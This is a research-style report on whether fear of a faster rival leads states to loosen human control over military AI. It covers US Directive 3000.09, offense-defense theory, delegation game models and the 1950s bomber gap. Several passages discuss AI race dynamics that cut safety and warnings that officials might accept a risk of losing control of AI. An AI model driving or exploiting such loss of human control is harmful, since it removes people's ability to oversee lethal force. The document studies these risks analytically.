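# Does the Belief That a Rival Is Faster Lead States to Loosen Human Control of Military AI?

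## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, to guide and fire weapons, and to help commanders choose between plans. For each use, someone has to settle how much a person must decide before the machine acts. Many officials and scholars hold that believing a rival's military AI is faster leads a state to give its own machines more freedom, even if the belief is wrong. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that no human can keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". He also asked, in a remark that Paul Scharre reproduced in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad".

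The physical problem behind the claim is that an attack can leave people very little time to decide how to respond. On the night of January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's radar-guided Phalanx gun destroyed it. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, put the missile's speed at about 600 miles an hour and the time left before impact at about four seconds, according to Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Four seconds leaves a sailor almost no time to look at a radar track, judge it hostile and approve a burst. Phalanx can search for a target, track it, fire at it and judge the result on its own, according to the U.S. Navy. The Navy wanted responses that "exceed human reaction times", as Kunstmann (2025) puts it in *Close-in Weapons Systems*.

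Still, the Gravely episode is not an example of the claim, because nothing in it suggests that anyone loosened a rule because of a belief about Houthi computers. The Navy introduced Phalanx in 1980, and neither CNN nor Navy Times reported whether the crew was running the gun in an automatic mode. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defense official denied that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated and would not explain why the ship's longer-range defenses had not stopped the missile.

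### Three meanings of "faster"

Engagement tempo is how quickly a weapon or unit can detect, decide on and strike a target; Phalanx is an extreme case. Decision tempo is how quickly commanders can understand a situation, decide what to do and issue orders. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded the forces that defend North America, was referring to decision tempo in February 2020 when he told senators that people should supervise a system rather than approve each of its steps, so as to decide "at the speed of relevance". His testimony appears in *The End of the Loop*, a critique of such language by Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer. Adoption tempo is how quickly a military buys, tests and fields new technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's November 2026 guidance on counter-drone weapons concerned adoption tempo. It aimed to reform lengthy approval processes for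 buying and fielding those weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

People confuse these meanings because they use the same words for all of them. Fox News, reporting on an earlier Hegseth order for a surge in drone buying, wrote that America's adversaries had a "head start" in small drones. A rival that has bought more remotely piloted drones than the United States is ahead in adoption, but that doesn't necessarily mean its drones react faster or its generals decide sooner. An official who hears "they are ahead" and concludes that American weapons must fire with less supervision is treating a lag in adoption as a lag in engagement speed.

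Faster adoption is also easy to confuse with looser control because some of the steps that slow a purchase are themselves controls. Cutting a test of how a weapon fails both speeds up adoption and loosens control, whereas cutting a duplicate contracting form only speeds up adoption. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked separately about changes that would accelerate fielding, compress testing, or curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force. "Loosening of controls" here means any change that reduces human approval, time for review, testing or senior sign-off before a machine acts or enters service, so faster fielding alone does not count.

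### What human control consists of

Most writers describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system finds, chooses and attacks a target. A human in the loop approves each attack. A human on the loop watches and can stop the system. When humans are out of the loop, no one can intervene after the system is activated.

Whether a person counts as in or on the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only speed and following distance. The labels also set no standard for the quality of the person's involvement, so Human Rights Watch (2013) classed some weapons with a person formally on the loop as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter.

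The degree of human control over a weapon can also change without any change to the weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. A military that owns such a drone could loosen its controls by rewriting a standing order, and outsiders would see nothing new on the battlefield, at least at first.

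The best-documented set of controls is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It made the United States the first nation with an official policy on autonomous weapons, as Gubrud (2012) pointed out in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further update. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call this the most commonly cited definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks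 counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

The central requirement in both editions is that designers build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. This does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though readers often think it does. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. The vagueness makes evidence harder to find, because the department could allow much less judgment in practice without changing the text.

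The rules that accompany the phrase are firmer. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check its testing, its legal review and its limits on the length of an engagement. The department exempts several categories from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, since a person picks their targets. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too sudden or numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons target equipment and not people. The Phalanx gun fits that description. The department therefore allowed for fast engagements from the start, but mainly for close defense and with someone able to stop the weapon.

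Comparing the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) with the 2023 version shows how hard it can be to say that a state has "loosened" its rules.

| Control | 2012 | 2023 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Same phrase | Unchanged |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operating conditions | Tighter |
| Standard for testing and training | "Ensure" that the weapon functions as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does | Softer |
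| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms | Also weapons located away from the base they defend, and those defending uncrewed vehicles | Looser |
| Approved weapons that later change | No explicit rule on new approval | New approval if algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially | Tighter |

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, read the new limit on area as ruling out weapons without bounds in time and geography. He also pointed out that under the old rule people were beside the defensive weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, a safeguard that the wider exemption removed. Since 2023 the department can put a supervised air-defense system on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, even if the attacks it defends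 against are not sudden or massed.

The department also made two smaller edits in 2023. It removed a 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not choose new targets when its communications fail. The practical effect is probably small, because any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. The department also rewrote the waiver for urgent military need. The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review, but the 2023 clause, in the full copy at AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, lacks that exception. A separate duty to carry out legal reviews remains elsewhere in the directive.

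It is unclear whether fear of a faster rival caused any of this. The official explanation, in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), cites advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and changes in the security environment. The last of these could include fear of Chinese speed or many other things. Practice is even harder to observe, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the review to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

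### Software that recommends and weapons that choose

The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, which include much of the military AI in current use. One kind is decision-support software, which recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, divide a military operation into the decision to begin it, the process of finding and choosing targets, and the use of particular weapons against those targets. Decision-support software works in the second stage and autonomous weapons in the third.

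A state can raise its decision tempo a great deal while a person still approves every attack. Whether control has loosened depends on how much scrutiny that approval involves. If software offers a commander ten times as many targets and the staff stays the same size, each target gets a tenth of the attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this worse because it is hard to resist in a hurry. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still in the loop but exercises very little control. For decision-support systems, it is therefore much more useful to know how much time and information reviewers have, and how often they reject recommendations, than to know who must formally approve.

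### Four links that can each fail

A state has a perceived tempo disadvantage when it believes that a rival is, or soon will be, faster in one of the three senses, whether or not this is true. The claim that such a belief loosens human control breaks into four parts:

1. A state believes that a rival is faster.
2. The belief is accurate, or it is not.
3. The belief alters the state's rules or practice.
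4. The change would not have happened anyway.

Public speeches are weak evidence that the belief exists, because an official who wants a larger budget has reason to describe the enemy as fast, whatever the intelligence estimates show. Internal estimates and private deliberations are stronger evidence.

A state can loosen controls because of a false belief as well as a true one, so the claim does not depend on whether the belief is accurate. Accuracy matters most for choosing a remedy. Better information might calm a state that has overestimated its rival, but it would confirm the fear of a state whose rival really is faster.

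Evidence that the belief had an effect must include a dated change in a particular control and some sign that the people who made the change were acting on the belief. A new fast weapon is not enough. The Gravely's gun does not qualify because no rule changed, even though the threat was real and too fast for a human. The 2023 directive meets only the first condition, because the department widened an exemption but stated no motive for doing so.

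A state may fear that it is already behind, as in the talk of a "head start" in small drones, or it may fear losing a lead. Work expressed the second fear in a press report reposted by the peace-research site Transcend. He said that China and Russia were building battle networks "as good as our own" and that the United States wanted to "win as quickly as we have been able to do in the past". He was describing parity in how far each side could see and shoot. The difference between the two fears affects how the claim can be tested. A state that thinks itself behind can point to a system its rival already has, and outsiders can later check whether that system existed and how fast it was, but a state guarding a lead may loosen its controls because of a machine that nobody has built yet.

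The last link is the hardest, because at least five other pressures lead toward the same loosening:

- Jamming cuts the radio link between operator and drone, so a drone that must finish its attack has to do so alone. This pressure would exist even against a slow enemy. It should show up in weapons that depend on a radio link and not in guns with a crew beside them.
- Workload grows when one person handles many machines. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". If workload is the cause, approval should thin out as the number of machines per operator rises, whatever anyone thinks of the rival.
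- Cost works in a similar way, since trained operators are expensive and cheap drones are not. Loosening should then follow budgets and shortages of personnel.
- Domestic politics can change the rules when a government changes. The 2026 White House memorandum reversed several oversight requirements of the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop, and a new president may do that with no new estimate of Chinese or Russian speed.
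- Commercial pressure comes from companies that sell autonomy. Just Security notes that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

These pressures can operate together, and some of them strengthen the belief. A company can sell an autonomous weapon by describing a fast enemy, and the official who buys it may repeat the description in good faith. The strongest evidence would be a comparison in which the belief changed and the other pressures did not. If the belief were the cause, controls would loosen soon after a new estimate of a rival's speed, in the functions where the estimate put the rival ahead, and tighten again when the estimate came down.

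## What offense-defense theory predicts about speed and control

Offense-defense theory holds that fear is most likely to push states into contests none of them wants when attacking is easier than defending. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic statement of the theory, deals with navies, railways and nuclear missiles, so applying it to human control of military AI takes an extra step. But it also explains how a mistaken belief about a rival can have the same effects as a true one, and the claim that states loosen control because they believe a rival is faster depends on this.

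### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. States face this problem because forces built for defense can often be used to attack. Britain, for example, could not protect its shipping lanes without a navy that could also raid coasts and cut off a rival's trade, whatever the British intended. No higher authority can enforce a state's promise of restraint, and even a sincere government cannot bind its successors.

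Jervis used Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt to show how cooperation breaks down among people who all want it. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter will chase the rabbit if he doubts the others will stay, and voicing his doubts gives them a reason to do the same.

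Officials can also fail to cooperate because they never consider it as an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did. In that comparison, building was clearly best for Britain, which would gain if Russia held back and avoid a serious loss if Russia went ahead. Nicholson never mentioned the case in which neither built. A defense ministry that asks only what happens if it automates, if its rival does, or if both do will probably conclude by the same reasoning that it should automate.

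Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. He pointed to the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed on how likely the Soviets were to build it and still have disagreed about the program, because they differed so much on how harmful coming second would be.

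Leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match their actual situation, and they often misjudge how their own arms look to other states. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis argues that a government that assumes everyone knows it is peaceful will take any objection as proof of bad intentions. By the same reasoning, a state sure that its own automated weapons are purely defensive will see a rival's matching program as evidence of aggression.

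### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the technology of the day (the offense-defense balance), and on whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Together these two factors give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
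|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states must arm as aggressors do, arms races are likely, and crises tend to become wars | The dilemma remains, but each side can be fairly safe without frightening the other much |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; a state that builds attack weapons gives warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy attack weapons, so anyone who does reveals an intention |

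He thought most periods of history came closest to the world where offensive and defensive forces look alike and defense is stronger. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous world, mainly because its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage.

"Advantage" can refer to cost or timing. Cost is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and it mostly affects arms races. Timing concerns whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack and then retaliate. This determines crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

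When striking first gives an advantage, fear of attack can reinforce itself. Suppose two states both prefer peace, but whichever attacks first will destroy much of the other's force on the ground. State A may consider attacking simply because it thinks B might. B can work this out, so it has reason to fear A even if it knows that A is peaceful. That fear gives B a reason to attack, which A can work out too, so both move closer to war before either has done anything. Jervis compared states in this position to a police officer in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon.

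The theory concerns arming and attacking, but it bears on human control because approval takes time, and the importance of that delay depends on what a state loses by acting second. If a state can absorb a first strike and respond the next day, waiting two minutes for a commander's decision does almost no harm. If the strike would destroy the weapons needed to respond, those two minutes could lose the war, and handing the decision to a machine starts to look prudent. So the theory predicts looser control where the first move matters, rather than wherever the rival is fast. Jervis noted that weapons which are vulnerable only after launch create no pressure to fire early. The Phalanx gun on the USS Gravely reacts in seconds, but it has no target until someone else has fired, so automating it gives a rival no new reason to strike first.

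### Why autonomous weapons might belong in the dangerous corner

Altmann and Sauer's argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) puts autonomous weapons in the worst of Jervis's four worlds, though they did not use his categories. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and wrote in favor of a ban.

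Offense-defense theory's strongest point here is that rivals may struggle to tell human-controlled weapons from autonomous ones. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, because the difference may be only a software setting. No government would let a rival inspect the software that runs its weapons, and even if it did, it could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left. A state that keeps people in control therefore has no easy way to show it. Its rival must rely on speeches, doctrine and guesswork, which leave plenty of room for exaggeration.

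Altmann and Sauer also argued that attack would gain the advantage because uncrewed weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, can be cheap, and are hard to stop in swarms that arrive from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones. This part of their case is weaker, because they conceded that none of these features was radically new and that small drones carry only a few hundred grams, which limits their destructive power. They were most worried about strikes on leaders, antennas and sensors, where a small charge is enough.

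In their account of a crisis, two states deploy swarms close to each other, and each swarm's software must react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second, or its side may lose the swarm. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, the swarm evades or shoots back, and the other swarm responds before any person knows what has happened. Neither side can test this interaction in advance, because neither has the other's software. They cite two precedents from commerce. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was on sale at Amazon for $23.7 million, and in May 2010 high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange. Circuit breakers halted the trading, but no equivalent authority exists between hostile armies.

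These are analogies, since no two autonomous swarms had met in a crisis when Altmann and Sauer wrote. They acknowledged that their escalation mechanism would not operate against an adversary without such weapons. A military can also write limits into its own software, but a commander who fears a faster swarm will want to remove limits that slow the response.

Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only against things faster than human reactions, such as cyberattacks. But he also raised the possibility of a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", in which case the United States would have to decide how best to compete. The restraint he described therefore depended on what the United States believed about a competitor's restraint.

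### Weak retaliation and the temptation to automate

In "When Speed Kills" (2019), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, asked how two characteristics of autonomous weapons affect arms races and deterrence. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, these are the potential for faster operations and the potential for less human control over battlefield choices. Writers on this subject often merge the two, but decision-support software can speed up operations without reducing human control.

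Horowitz's best-known hypothesis concerns nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan's *Risky Business*, he proposed at a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, that the less secure a leader believes the country's second-strike capability to be, the likelier the country is to use autonomous systems in its nuclear forces. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026) develops this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where he expects countries that see themselves as highly vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about automating nuclear forces. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said of the planned B-21 that he liked "the man in the loop", and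 in 2022 the Pentagon formally committed itself to human involvement in every action critical to a president's nuclear decisions.

The hypothesis fits Jervis well, since a state that can always retaliate loses little by waiting. The supporting cases are weaker. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes that interest to Russia's sense that its *conventional* forces are inferior, which leads it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is a different weakness from doubt about its ability to retaliate. Britain and China, whose missile submarines must pass through known chokepoints, have both said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Such statements are easy to make, but they are not what the hypothesis would predict. Horowitz calls it an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

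He adds that a government expecting to lose a conventional war at machine speed may fear it won't have time to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or pre-delegation, which gives subordinates or a machine authority in advance to use force under stated conditions. The rival would be ahead in drones, but the government would loosen control over missiles, so a researcher who looked only at the functions where the rival was ahead would miss the change.

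### The threshold for delegating

A small game makes the logic exact. Each of two states either keeps human control of its weapons or delegates attack decisions to machines. Delegating costs c, the expected harm from accidents. A state that delegates alone gains g from being faster. A state that keeps control against a rival that delegates loses L. If both delegate, neither gains on the other and each pays only for its own accidents. One state's payoffs are then:

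| | Rival keeps control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep human control** | 0 | −L |
| **Delegate** | g − c | −c |

Let p be the chance, as the state sees it, that its rival delegates. Keeping control is worth −pL on average, and delegating is worth (1 − p)g − c. When g is smaller than L, delegating is better if

p > (c − g) / (L − g).

If g = 2, c = 4 and L = 10, the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25, so a state may delegate even if it thinks its rival will probably keep human control. If accidents are twice as harmful, with c = 8, the threshold rises to 0.75. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values, but the formula shows which quantities change the threshold and in which direction.

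With c = 4, the game is a stag hunt, with outcomes ranked in the same order as in Jervis's version. Each state does best when both keep control (0), next best when it delegates alone (−2), worse when both delegate (−4), and worst when it keeps control alone (−10). Mutual control and mutual delegation can both last, because in either case a state that switched alone would do worse. Which one results depends on what each state expects the other to do.

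If the harm from accidents is smaller than the gain from going first, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 1, delegating alone yields 1, compared with 0 from mutual control, so each state delegates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with −1. If the harm from accidents is greater than L, neither state delegates.

A belief about the rival can therefore change a state's choice only when c lies between g and L. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would loosen its controls even if it were certain that the rival would not, so an analyst would be wrong to attribute the loosening to fear of the rival. Reliable automation with a low c, such as a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, probably fits this case. Fear can most affect decisions about weapons whose accidents are serious but still seem preferable to defeat.

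Within that range, an error is enough to make a state delegate. Suppose the true chance that the rival will delegate is 0.1, and an alarming briefing raises the estimate to 0.3. The state crosses the threshold of 0.25 and delegates. Overestimating L has the same effect. A state that correctly puts p at 0.2 will keep control if it thinks it would lose 10 by being slower. If it comes to believe that it would lose 20, the threshold falls to 2/18, about 0.11, and it delegates without changing its opinion of the rival's intentions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry about far more powerful systems, warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

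When the rival learns or suspects what has happened, its own estimate of p rises above 0.25 and it delegates too. Both states now get −4 when they could have had 0, and the original briefing appears to have been right all along. Correcting the mistake will not restore human control, because each state now correctly believes that the other delegates, and a state that went back to human control alone would get −10. Controls might therefore stay loose long after intelligence agencies had withdrawn the estimate that led states to loosen them, so the absence of later tightening would not prove that the estimate had no effect.

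Horowitz's hypothesis about retaliation amounts to a claim about L, the loss from being slower. If a secure second strike cuts L from 10 to 5, the threshold for delegating rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. If it cuts L to 4, the state never delegates.

Horowitz's 2026 essay, which also bears on c, describes three stages in the life of a technology. In the first, people expect more of it than it can do, and automation bias is common. In the second, after disappointments, they trust it less than it deserves. In the third, expectations roughly match performance. The formula uses the accident cost that officials *perceive*, so early enthusiasm lowers the threshold. If the true cost is 4, an official who estimates it at 3 will delegate once p passes 0.125, and one who estimates it at 2 will delegate even without fearing the rival. States may thus be most willing to hand over decisions when the machines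 are least ready.

### A race in which safety is the thing to cut

In practice, states choose how long to test, how many failures to tolerate and how much review to require, rather than making a single choice between control and delegation. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a graded choice of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, though they thought it also applied to other technology races with a large prize for finishing first. In this report's terms, the model describes adoption tempo, and testing is the control that loosens.

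Each of n teams has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ. Each picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is x − s, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

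Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. Lowering safety also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the team stops there, or at complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams (n) or more enmity (e). It rises with μ, because when skill matters more, cutting safety raises the chance of winning by less.

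The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues concerned information. If every team knows every capability, the leader can look over its shoulder. It needs only enough speed to make it not worth the second team's while to cut corners and overtake, so it sets s at the gap between them divided by e. A leader far ahead can afford to be careful, while one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. For two rivals with e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

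| Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but neither private nor public knowledge is always safer than the other. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent under public knowledge and 56 percent when each side knows only its own strength.

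States rarely choose to stay ignorant, and a real state knows something about its own abilities. A more serious limitation is the assumption that the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. It also adds a parameter for decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of victory. Rivals who learn about each other's abilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are closely matched and cut safety drastically. In this model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive.

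So the advice for governments depends on what kind of race military AI is, and the evidence is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an old one. Altmann and Sauer describe weapon autonomy as an evolutionary step from existing drones, which would make accurate information about a close rival risky. But they also say software is easy to copy or steal and leads will not last. If so, finishing second does little harm, and a state has less reason to cut its testing to finish first. The race to the hydrogen bomb, in which states feared a lasting disadvantage, may be a poor guide to a race in drone software.

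Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a case in which ignorance did harm. The Americans pursued the atomic bomb partly because they did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that, had he known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Good information would have revealed a wide gap in that case, whereas disclosure is dangerous in these models when it reveals a narrow one.

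### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Critics such as the political scientist Keir Lieber have long doubted that analysts can tell whether current technology favors offense or defense. Jervis's own article contains much of the evidence for this doubt. He wrote that there was "no simple way to determine which is dominant", and that statesmen had got it wrong before both world wars. The first studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defense, since a $20,000 missile could destroy a $500,000 tank. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis gave no firm verdict about his own decade. He also thought that nobody could readily sort naval forces or tactical aircraft into offensive and defensive kinds.

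Autonomous weapons are even harder to classify as offensive or defensive. A swarm that protects a harbor from boats can also attack someone else's harbor. Faster reactions help defenders stop an incoming missile, but they also help attackers overwhelm defenses. Altmann and Sauer were confident that attack would gain most, based on demonstrations such as Perdix and expectations about future swarms, but they admitted it was unclear how countermeasures such as jammers, lasers and nets would develop.

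This objection weakens predictions drawn from technology more than predictions drawn from belief. If experts cannot tell who has the advantage, generals cannot either, and they will act on whatever they believe. But a theory of beliefs becomes circular if an analyst infers from a state's loosened controls that it felt vulnerable, then cites that vulnerability as the cause. Evidence for p and L has to come from sources other than the behavior they are meant to explain, such as intelligence estimates written before the change.

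### Losing faster, and commanders who want weapons that work

Sullivan records Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed may let a country win a conflict faster but may equally lead to a quicker loss. The game above leaves out this risk because it treats two delegating states as even. If machines can escalate against each other before anyone can intervene, causing a harm d only when both states delegate, the threshold becomes (c − g)/(L − g − d). With the earlier numbers, d = 4 doubles the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, and with d = 6 delegation is never the better choice. A state that takes Altmann and Sauer's runaway swarms seriously therefore has a reason to keep people in control, if it expects to share in the harm.

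Harm to a rival doesn't make a state more cautious about delegating. Suppose one state's accidents also injure its rival, through stray missiles or a war neither intended. Each state suffers its rival's accidents whether or not it delegates itself, so this harm doesn't change its threshold for delegating, even though it makes mutual delegation worse for both.

Militaries may be more reluctant to loosen human control than the theory assumes. "Militaries want their systems to work," Horowitz writes, and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not. Commanders also like full control of their weapons, and leaders usually avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. He reports that difficulty in validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Experience supports this caution, since false confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of friend and foe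 led to deadly attacks on friendly forces in 2003. Altmann and Sauer expect the pressure for speed to prevail eventually, but they agree that militaries have a reason to keep people involved in decisions, because machines could kill their own side faster than anyone could intervene.

In the game, this amounts to a high c, but the people who set policy may not share it. Horowitz notes that military reluctance could collide with political leaders' desire to speed up adoption. Suppose a general rates the harm from accidents at 8 and a minister rates it at 4, and both think there is an even chance that the rival will delegate. The general's threshold for delegating is 0.75 and the minister's is 0.25, so with the same weapon and the same intelligence, the general would keep human control and the minister would delegate. The outcome then depends on which of them has to approve the decision.

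A state can also respond to a fast rival without loosening control. Faster warning can give the person who decides more time, as Horowitz points out. If better sensors reduce the loss from keeping control, say from 10 to 6, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5 while a human still approves every attack. Hardened or dispersed forces would work the same way. A state that believes it is slower may therefore spend money on sensors and shelters instead of loosening control.

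Reluctance to loosen human control should be greatest for nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand that decision to a machine, although arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could still make people more likely to start a war. Autocracies may be the exception. Horowitz suggests that rulers who distrust their own officers could want algorithms that carry out a launch order without anyone in between who might refuse. Such a ruler would loosen human control out of fear of his own soldiers, whatever he believed about a foreign rival's speed.

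## How estimates of rival capability compared with the facts

American intelligence agencies concluded twice in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range weapons, first in bombers and then in missiles. Historians can now compare the secret estimates with later counts of Soviet weapons, which makes the two episodes unusually clear tests of whether a fear of falling behind was accurate. Both fears were about adoption tempo, or how fast the Soviet Union could build and field a weapon. That speed mattered partly because a large Soviet missile force could have destroyed American bombers before they took off.

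### The bomber gap

On July 13, 1955, American attachés in Moscow watched ten Bison jet bombers fly over the Aviation Day display, then nine, then nine more. Air Force analysts concluded that the Soviets must have built about twice the 28 they had shown. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets appear to have flown the same ten aircraft past in different formations, and those ten were probably all they had. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a history excerpted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, treats the repeated fly-past as an unconfirmed theory.

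In March 1956 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint forecast for policymakers. They estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears (turboprop bombers) and projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service through the Cold War.

Kaplan explains that the Air Force had reached its numbers by combining assumptions. Analysts worked out the floor space of the Moscow plant that made the Bison, partly from captured German photographs. They then assumed two labor shifts, a rate of output that would rise as workers gained experience, and a second plant that nobody had seen. The result was about 500 long-range bombers. Analysts trusted this figure because it matched the number that American targeting studies suggested the Soviets would need to attack the United States.

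A small group of CIA economists under Ed Proctor found the mistake by studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. The Air Force thought the plant built Bisons in batches of ten. The economists found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Another marking gave each plane's date of manufacture, and the dates left no time for the plant to have built the missing aircraft. The Soviets were therefore building in batches of five, about half the output the Air Force believed. U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases in July 1956 and found no Bisons, which helped the White House refuse the Air Force extra B-52s.

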